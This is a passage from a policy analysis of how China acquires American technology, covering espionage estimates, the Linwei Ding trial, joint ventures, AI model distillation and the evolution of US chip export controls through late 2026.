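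Ciuriak and Ptashkina base their own estimate on the 129 billion dollars that foreigners paid to use American intellectual property in 2019. They assume that secrets leak at the same rate as shops lose stock, 1.62 per cent, which gives about 2 billion dollars a year. This is also an argument by analogy, and the result is probably too low, because firms seldom license the secrets they value most and licensing income therefore leaves them out. In the Sinovel case alone, the judge put the American victim's loss at more than 550 million dollars.

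*How Much Have the Chinese Actually Taken?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, puts the loss from Chinese hacking at 20 to 30 billion dollars a year, excluding theft by spies inside companies. Its total of 600 billion dollars covers more than two decades. The annual figure is the most useful of the three because it concerns China and one method of theft, but it too rests on expert judgement, and estimates that range from 2 billion to 600 billion dollars are too uncertain to base policy on.

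### Known cases, and the trial of Linwei Ding

CSIS lists 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Of those whose purpose it could identify, 54 per cent sought commercial technology and 29 per cent sought military technology. That makes about five known commercial cases a year. The list omits smuggling and more than 1,200 lawsuits that American companies have brought over intellectual property, and it counts every case equally, whether the target was a paint formula or data on the F-35 fighter.

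The list partly supports Spalding's view of who directs the theft. Chinese soldiers or officials took part directly in 49 per cent of the cases, and private Chinese citizens acted in another 41 per cent. Reported cases fell sharply after Xi and President Barack Obama agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial spying by governments, then recovered within a year. If an order from the top caused the fall, the state controlled much of the hacking. But the IP Commission dated the decline from about 2014 and thought a crackdown on army hacking units might explain it.

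A House subcommittee estimated that about 80 per cent of American prosecutions for economic espionage involve conduct that would benefit China (The Washington Times, 2024). "China" here can mean a ministry or a start-up with three employees. American law distinguishes between the two, and the best-known AI case depended on that distinction.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal account. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the files described Google's AI processors, the cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A Chinese start-up had offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors showed that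 he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and that he applied to a Shanghai city government talent programme.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. At most, he wrote, Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and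 feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

Ding's lawyers had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day short of a year in prison, and Ding is appealing. The State Department treated the theft more seriously. In October it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, which invests in Chinese start-ups, under a law against "significant" theft of trade secrets, according to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Google's security failed, since one employee copied its plans for a year, but if his lawyers were right that he never used or transferred them, China gained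 almost nothing.

### What spying did for East Germany

The best evidence of how industrial espionage affects a whole economy comes from East Germany. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept a database of everything its informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck and lists 189,725 items, each with a date, a source and keywords.

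Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the keywords to assign the items to industries. For each industry they calculated total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, in East and West Germany. They tested whether the East caught up faster in industries where its spies had recently delivered more, allowing for ordinary research and for how far behind each industry had started. It did. Because spies might have been sent where catching up was already easy, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the test using only the informants who were in place at the outset, and again using informants who suddenly stopped reporting. The effect persisted. They estimate that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War.

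A few high-quality items produced most of East Germany's gain from espionage, and industries already close to the Western frontier gained most. Glitz and Meyersson also found, in a 2017 working paper, that espionage crowded out the country's own research. In electronics, the productivity gap was still 416 per cent with espionage, though it would have been 562 per cent without it.

Ciuriak and Ptashkina regard the East German result as a ceiling for other countries, because the two Germanies shared a technical tradition and an embargo closed most legal routes to Western technology. The 13.3 per cent comes to about 0.7 per cent a year over twenty years. China's economy grew by about 9 per cent a year in the two decades to 2019, so spying as productive as the Stasi's would account for roughly a twelfth of that growth. The ceiling may be too low for particular industries, because a hacker can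 copy a whole server while a Stasi informant had to smuggle out documents. For the Chinese economy as a whole, though, a twelfth looks too high, because China could also buy, license and study what East Germany had to steal.

### Joint ventures

Most economists call forced technology transfer "quid pro quo". Many developing countries practised it in the 1970s, and China kept it up for longer.

Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015), in *Quid Pro Quo*, used a model of the world economy to estimate what China gained from forced technology transfer. The model includes technology capital, which is know-how that a firm can use in several countries at once. For example, a carmaker that has designed a model for Germany can build it in China without designing it again. China's demand for a share of the design works like a tax on entry, which the carmaker weighs against the size of the market. The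 economists worked out how heavy the tax must have been to produce the investment that China actually received, a step they call reverse engineering in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*. They then ran the model without the tax and found that the policy had produced large welfare gains for China and losses for the countries that invested there. However, they infer the transfers from investment flows, so if red tape or poor courts also kept investors away, the model may count some of that effect as a demand for technology.

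In a 2018 working paper, Kun Jiang, Wolfgang Keller and colleagues studied all the international joint ventures in China from 1998 to 2007, about a quarter of the world's. Foreigners tended to choose Chinese partners that were already larger, more productive and more often subsidised, so simply comparing firms would overstate the benefit of a joint venture. After adjusting for this, they still found that technology passed to the venture, its Chinese parent and other Chinese firms in the same industry. Those other firms gained perhaps twice as much from joint ventures as from factories that foreigners owned outright.

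Cars allow a sharper test of whether joint ventures pass on knowledge, because owner surveys rate each model on many separate features. If BMW is best at engines and its Chinese partner learns from it, the partner should improve more on engines than on seats. In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese carmakers did come to share their foreign partners' strengths. Much of the knowledge spread through suppliers that served both firms and workers who changed employers. But the ownership tie explains only 8.3 per cent of the improvement in the Chinese partners' own models between 2001 and 2014.

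That figure leaves out what all Chinese carmakers learned from nearby foreign factories, so the full foreign contribution was larger. It still suggests that compulsion added little. In a 2023 version, Bai and colleagues compared the policy with one that let foreigners invest freely, and found that the actual policy had raised sales of the partners' models by 0.9 to 3.9 per cent. BYD, now the leading Chinese maker of electric cars, began as a battery company and grew without a large foreign partner like those of the big state carmakers.

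### The Section 301 findings and the money in Silicon Valley

The US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, published his office's case against these practices in March 2018. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government retaliate against unfair foreign practices, and the findings became the legal basis for Trump's first tariffs on China. Lighthizer's investigators accused China of:

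- using ownership limits and permits to press foreign firms to hand over technology;
- imposing licensing rules that favoured Chinese buyers, for example by giving them the rights to any improvements they made;
- steering the purchase of American companies in industries that the state wanted to build up;
- breaking into American commercial networks.

The licensing complaint was the easiest to prove because the rules were published, and Beijing repealed the main ones in 2019. Pressure on individual firms was harder to document. Companies feared losing the market if they complained, so the investigators relied on confidential accounts and surveys. In one survey, by the US-China Business Council, 19 per cent of firms reported a request to transfer technology in the past year. Chinese officials answered that no law required transfers and that the companies had signed freely. Most had, but a carmaker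 may accept a bad bargain because its rival otherwise will, and then both end up training a competitor. The 19 per cent figure covers only requests, so it doesn't show how many firms complied or what they gave up.

The evidence on investment also doesn't show how much technology China gained. A 2018 study by Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh for the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley found that Chinese investors had joined 10 to 16 per cent of American venture-capital deals between 2015 and 2017, many of them in AI and robotics. These deals were opportunities to learn about technology, but the study's count doesn't show what the investors learned. Brown and Singh argued that a small stake could let an investor see a start-up's plans without triggering the federal review of foreign takeovers, which covered only purchases that gave control. Congress accepted their argument in 2018 and extended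 the review to minority stakes in sensitive technology.

Chinese direct investment in the United States was already falling by then, partly because Beijing had restricted capital leaving China. Rhodium Group's figures show that it fell from about 46 billion dollars in 2016 to about 5 billion in 2018. Chinese laboratories have made most of their progress on large AI models since that decline.

### Scientists and the China Initiative

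China began its Thousand Talents programme in 2008 to attract scientists and their research. Some recruits broke the law, and *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington think-tank ITIF, names Xiaoqing Zheng, who worked at General Electric, and Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical. It also cites a report that 600 recruits had jobs in American companies. Most broke no law by accepting a second salary, though some hid it from their employers.

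In November 2018 the Justice Department set up the China Initiative to pursue such cases. Its best result was the conviction of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, who was sentenced to twenty years in prison for trying to obtain designs for General Electric's jet-engine fan blades. No other case is stronger evidence for Spalding's claim that the Chinese state directs such theft.

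The overall record was much weaker. In late 2021, reporters at *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly nine in ten of them of Chinese descent. Roughly a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Only 19 cases included a charge of economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. Many academics faced charges of hiding ties to China on grant forms. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee a few months before prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, saying its name had fed a perception of bias.

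The conviction rate of a quarter understates how often the prosecutors were right, because it includes fugitives and defendants abroad. But the initiative also harmed American science. Yu Xie and colleagues found in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2023) that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75 per cent after the initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. Covid and better Chinese salaries may explain part of the rise. In the researchers' survey of some 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent, 61 per cent had thought about leaving. Scientists who leave take more knowledge with them than most thieves could steal, as Washington had learned from Qian Xuesen, whom it accused of communism and held for five years before letting him go.

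### Distillation

Distillation is the newest channel. An engineer sends a strong model thousands or millions of questions, collects its answers, preferably with the working shown, and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the expensive trial and error. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but American companies object when rivals distil theirs, which their terms of service forbid. It is less clear whether this is theft in law, since copyright generally doesn't protect machine-written text.

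OpenAI, which competes with cheap Chinese models, said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and repeated the charge to a House committee in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, citing IP addresses and other technical traces. It also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

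If 16 million exchanges held 2,000 tokens each (the word fragments that models read and write), they would total 32 billion tokens, about a fifth of one per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But a small amount of excellent material can greatly improve a model in the later stages of training. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford had a Google model reason through 1,000 questions, then trained another model on the results for under 50 dollars of compute. The resulting model did very well at competition mathematics, but they had started from Alibaba's Qwen, which had already learned a great deal. Distillation of this kind brings out ability acquired in earlier training, which a laboratory must still pay for.

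The accused firms deny that they depend on distillation. In material published with its 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek denied deliberately distilling OpenAI's models. It conceded that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Moonshot credits its own designs. Neither company's statement addresses Anthropic's account-by-account allegations. Anthropic can show what prompts were sent from the accounts, but not how the laboratories used the answers.

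In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sided with the American companies in a memorandum to federal agencies. He accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He promised to share intelligence with American laboratories, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to punish those responsible. He acknowledged that distilled models don't fully match the originals' performance, though they can look comparable on some tests at a fraction of the cost.

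To measure how much distillation helps, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the answers taken from American models, and only the accused laboratories could do that. The evidence doesn't support a precise figure, but its direction is fairly clear. Distillation probably shortens the lag behind the American leaders by some months, but it can't account for the data centres, training methods or engineers that a follower needs to stay that close.

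### What China paid for itself

China spent more than 3.6 trillion yuan (about 500 billion dollars) on research and development in 2024. That was 2.7 per cent of its GDP, up from 0.9 per cent in 2000. The OECD put China's 2023 spending, adjusted for price differences, at 96 per cent of the American total. Huawei alone spent about 25 billion dollars in 2024, as much as CSIS estimates Chinese hackers cost the United States in a year. Spending is an imperfect measure, and China puts a smaller share of it into basic science than the United States does, but a country that relied mainly on stolen designs would have little reason to spend so much.

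China also has many scientists and engineers. Researchers at Georgetown University projected in 2021 that Chinese universities would award about 77,000 doctorates a year in science and engineering by 2025, against about 40,000 in the United States. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of some 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, so study abroad helped, but DeepSeek could have hired mostly people trained in China.

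Spalding also counts industrial policy among China's weapons. CSIS estimated that the Chinese state spent at least 248 billion dollars supporting favoured industries in 2019, about 1.7 per cent of GDP and over four times the American share. Much of the money was wasted, but some of it paid for factories that lost money for years while their engineers learned. Foreign competitors whose shareholders want quicker returns can't easily match that advantage.

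The ways China acquired foreign technology vary by industry. Theft probably mattered most in military aviation, where no legal seller existed and hackers took data on the F-35 and the C-17 transport. High-speed rail began with trains and licences that China bought from Japanese and European firms. The founders of ATL, the company from which the battery giant CATL later emerged, bought a licence from Bell Labs in the United States, found that the batteries swelled, and fixed the fault themselves. In cars, the only industry where the effect has been measured well, forced partnership explains less than a tenth of the Chinese partners' improvement. No comparable study exists for chips or AI, so any percentage for those industries would be a guess.

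## How US technology controls work and how they have changed

Since 2018, the US government has concentrated on its powers over what American companies sell, who may buy it, and whose investment they accept, while American law can do little about hackers in China or scientists who decide to return there. The rules on sales and investment run to hundreds of pages and change several times a year. Most changes concern which goods and buyers require a licence, and how far the requirement extends outside the United States.

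### The legal tools

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, where BIS describes controlled goods, software and know-how under short codes, such as 3A090 for advanced chips. The code and the destination together determine whether the exporter must apply for a licence. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. Officials at the Defense, State and Energy departments can review an application along with BIS. Each rule sets the standard they apply. Under a "presumption of denial" they will almost certainly refuse the licence, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh the facts. The rules cover exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. Wilful violations can bring twenty years in prison.

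The Entity List restricts exports by buyer rather than by product. A listing usually covers everything under BIS's jurisdiction, including ordinary goods. A listed company can try to avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to any firm at least half owned by listed companies, but the change lasted only six weeks. China had announced worldwide controls on rare earths, and each side suspended its measure after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains. The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists a later notice that extends it. For now, a separate subsidiary stays off the list unless BIS names it.

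The foreign direct product rule lets BIS control goods that foreign companies make and ship. If a foreign factory makes a chip with American software or machines, the chip can count as a "direct product" of US technology, and its maker may need an American licence to sell it. Nearly every advanced foundry uses American tools, so in practice BIS can decide whom TSMC supplies. BIS also claims jurisdiction over foreign goods if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of their value, normally a quarter.

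During the Cold War, Washington depended more on its allies. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, met in Paris from 1950 to 1994. Its members, most of NATO plus Japan and later Australia, agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and each government enforced them under its own law. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold a Leningrad shipyard milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's state arms maker, Kongsberg, supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler kind. When the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the next year Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. The harm from the sale is hard to measure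 because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, but the case showed that CoCom depended on each ally's inspectors. The foreign direct product rule lets BIS act against the foreign company itself, which is quicker but gives the ally less reason to help.

Two other systems control investment. One is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies and can recommend that the president block them. In 2017 Trump stopped a Chinese-backed fund from buying Lattice Semiconductor, a chip designer in Oregon. More recently, the committee gained the power to review minority stakes that come with a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. Foreign investors must often notify the committee in advance if exporting the company's technology to them would require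 a licence. Adding a chip to the export control list can therefore bring more investments under review.

Limits on American investment in China are newer. Joe Biden ordered them in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. China has plenty of capital, so the rules mainly target the advice and contacts that experienced investors bring. Americans may not invest in Chinese firms that make the most advanced chips, AI systems for military use, or any AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). They must tell the Treasury about investments in firms whose AI systems took more than 10^23. At their full rated speed, 10,000 H100 chips would need about twelve days to reach the higher threshold. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and added supercomputers and hypersonic weapons.

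### The 2018 laws and the cut-off of Huawei

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018, in the same defence bill that strengthened the investment review. The previous export law had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept the system going with emergency powers. The new act gave BIS permanent authority and required it to identify "emerging" technologies that needed control. It also exempts the bureau from the usual requirement to publish draft rules for comment. BIS has issued most of its big chip rules as "interim final rules", which can take effect at once, while officials are still collecting comments.

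Huawei was the first major test of the new powers. After BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, American firms needed a licence to supply it, but TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed because they contained little American material. In May 2020 BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule so that foundries using American tools also needed a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs. Three months later it extended the requirement to almost any chip a foreign company might sell to Huawei, and TSMC stopped its shipments in mid-September. Later rules followed this model of restricting what foreign companies could make with American tools for named buyers.

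### The chip rules, with a worked example

The rule of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. In its questions and answers on the rule, BIS separates the controls on advanced computing from those on chipmaking. The computing controls covered advanced chips and the supercomputers that contain them. The chipmaking controls covered tools for Chinese plants that made more advanced processors and memory chips, and barred Americans from helping those plants without a licence.

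For chips, BIS needed a numerical limit. It took the number of operations a chip could do each second, in trillions, and multiplied it by the length of the numbers in bits. This puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

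312 × 16 = 4,992

Nvidia's A100 exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same score but a link cut to 400 gigabytes a second, which made it legal to sell there. Slower links matter most when thousands of chips train one model together, because the chips must constantly exchange partial results. They matter much less for work that fits on one chip. Nvidia modified its next product, the H100, in the same way to make the H800.

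BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the criteria a year later. BIS dropped the test of link speed and kept the 4,800 limit, under the name total processing performance (TPP). The A800 now needed a licence because its score had always been above the limit. To stop suppliers from offering clusters of small, dense chips, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A licence is also necessary in these cases:

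- TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92;
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just below these thresholds. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 where the band starts. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

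| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Link to other chips (GB a second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence since 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023, then licence |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence since 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | Free until October 2023, then licence |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025, then licence |
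| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence, with case-by-case review since January 2026 |

(Nvidia advertises double these speeds for the H100 and H200, on the assumption that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. BIS does not count that shortcut.)

The H20 also shows the weakness of the 2023 formula. Its memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes a second, against 3,350 for the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. The H20 could therefore beat the H100 at some of the work of answering users, even with a seventh of its arithmetic speed.

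From 17 November, the 2023 rule also required a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever the company wanted to install them. BIS extended the chip controls to about forty more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, through which chips might reach China. Japan and the Netherlands restricted more of their own chipmaking equipment the same year. This cooperation was closer to CoCom's method than any since CoCom ended.

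By December 2024 BIS was concentrating on the materials and tools that China needed to build its own AI chips. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, counted 140 additions to the Entity List. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes eight new entries on the control list for high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and the related software and know-how. Because most of this memory comes from South Korea, the control would have had little effect without the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also extended that rule to foreign chipmaking tools. These included some tools bound for a marked group of listed factories, if the tools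 contained even one chip made with American technology. Tools from Japan and the Netherlands were exempt because those governments ran their own controls.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under an arms embargo could expect to be refused. Every other country would be limited by default to about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, though data-centre operators that met security conditions could get a larger allowance. Most countries were in this middle group, including Switzerland, Israel and India, whose governments complained, as did Nvidia.

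Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. But BIS left the text on the books for another eighteen months, which confused exporters. The diffusion rule had moved the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad into one of its own sections, so exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed as well. For a year, companies could argue about whether a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence for the most powerful chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had not lapsed.

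### The H20 ban and the licensing of the H200

BIS can restrict a product without a new rule by writing to a company to say that the product now needs a licence. It did this in August 2022 with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, six weeks before the first chip rule, and again in April 2025 with the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speed. After the April letter, Nvidia wrote off about 4.5 billion dollars in inventory and purchase commitments. In July it said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales. The arrangement looked legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids charging for a licence application.

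Trump went further on 8 December 2025. He said Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit and nearly seven times the H20's. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January by moving some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,824 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above it.

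The rule has several other conditions:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which rules out new models built specially for China.
- The applicant must show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the supplier has shipped to users in the United States.
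- The Chinese buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must list remote users in China and seven other places, among them Russia and Iran.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.

The testing requirement brings the chips, which TSMC makes mostly in Taiwan, into the United States, where the government can collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff, imposed at the same time under a different law, and avoid calling it an export tax. As a side effect, a Chinese company can get a case-by-case review of an application for H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen, but its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip.

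### The November 2026 rule

BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 19 November 2026, and the rule took effect the same day. In its press release, BIS (2026) made the unusual admission that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A week earlier, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive. Tang (2026) reported in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that he had been under scrutiny for his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the Singapore firm suspected of diversion.

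**Remote access.** According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, BIS advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls. A Chinese laboratory that could not import an H100 could therefore lawfully rent one in Malaysia, if the data centre's owner was not also Chinese.

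The new rule attaches the licence requirement to the chips and does not redefine renting as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Under export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

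"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100s at 15,824 each. DeepSeek has said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score. That cluster would total 32.4 million TPP, 2.7 times the limit. Under this limit, a Chinese company may still rent enough computing power for research, smaller models or serving a modest number of users, but not for a training run like V3's on the same schedule.

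Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the clause addresses the more obvious workarounds. An operator must add together the compute in data centres that work as a unified whole. If a data centre starts with European customers and later takes on Chinese ones, the change of use can itself require a licence. The usual exemption for foreign goods with few American parts does not apply. A company might still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would help it far more with running finished models, which can work in many separate copies, than with training a large one.

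Operators that were already selling this much compute to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will consider applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese firm tries to buy the same chips abroad. The clause's strictness will depend largely on those decisions. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of past rentals contestable, so operators may face disputes over deals they believed were lawful.

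The clause exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat. But an inspector could not tell from the hardware how it is used, and would have to check the software and records.

Advanced chips now also need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. So Microsoft can equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there can't. BIS says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse status in the export rules.

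On 1 December Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His objection has some merit, because the exemption favours American cloud companies even over rivals that have done nothing wrong. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice. The Megaspeed affair may explain why BIS included Singapore, but it does not explain why it included Brazil. Washington has been loosening its controls elsewhere, and in July BIS announced an easing for the United Arab Emirates.

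**Chip design.** The third change affects foundries and the firms that package chips. In 2024 TSMC learned that a chip it had made for a Chinese design company, Sophgo, matched one inside a Huawei AI processor. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule titled *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It requires a foundry to presume that any chip made with a 16-nanometre or finer process is a restricted AI chip unless it has good grounds to think otherwise. The foundry has such grounds if the designer holds a trusted status, which BIS calls "approved" or "authorized", or if a trusted packaging firm confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 54 billion in the A100.

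The November rule narrows these routes for designers that are based in, or have a parent company in, a country for which advanced chips need a licence. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a South Korean trade press story, explains that the rule targets Chinese companies that order chips through shell companies in third countries. The story warns that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms, which had used the route to handle such orders quickly, could lose business. Genuine start-ups in Singapore or Malaysia will also have to wait longer. Designers can still seek approved status, and BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) had already extended the application deadline to 31 December.

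The rule deletes most of the diffusion rule, restoring the licence requirements that applied to China and the other countries covered in 2023 and removing the worldwide ones.

### Controls on AI models

The diffusion rule was also the first to put AI models themselves on the control list. It covered the weights of closed models, which their developers keep private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. At full rated speed, 10,000 H100s would need almost four months to do that many. The rule exempted models with open weights. A laboratory would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to a server in most countries. BIS never enforced this control, and the November rule removed it.

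Even so, the government had by then used export controls against models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Earlier that month, an executive order had set out a voluntary framework under which laboratories would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but a Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, at least for the largest laboratories, since a request carries more weight once the government has shown that it can take a product off the market.

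The legal basis is harder to judge. According to Wiley, BIS has long held that a company isn't exporting when foreigners use software on its American server, provided that they can't download it and receive no controlled technology. Most customers use Anthropic's models this way. If Commerce can control such use, its authority covers much more of the software industry than its earlier opinions implied.

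### Chip provisions before Congress

In early December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill, and the Washington Sun reported on 3 December that lawmakers were looking for Trump's approval before they moved. Several proposals from the past two years show what members have wanted:

- The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, so that BIS could tell when a processor sold to Malaysia turned up in China.
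- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give congressional committees time to review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as they can with arms sales.
- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would write remote access into the 2018 export law.
- The GAIN AI Act would make suppliers offer advanced chips to American buyers before they exported them to China. Congress left it out of the previous year's defence act.

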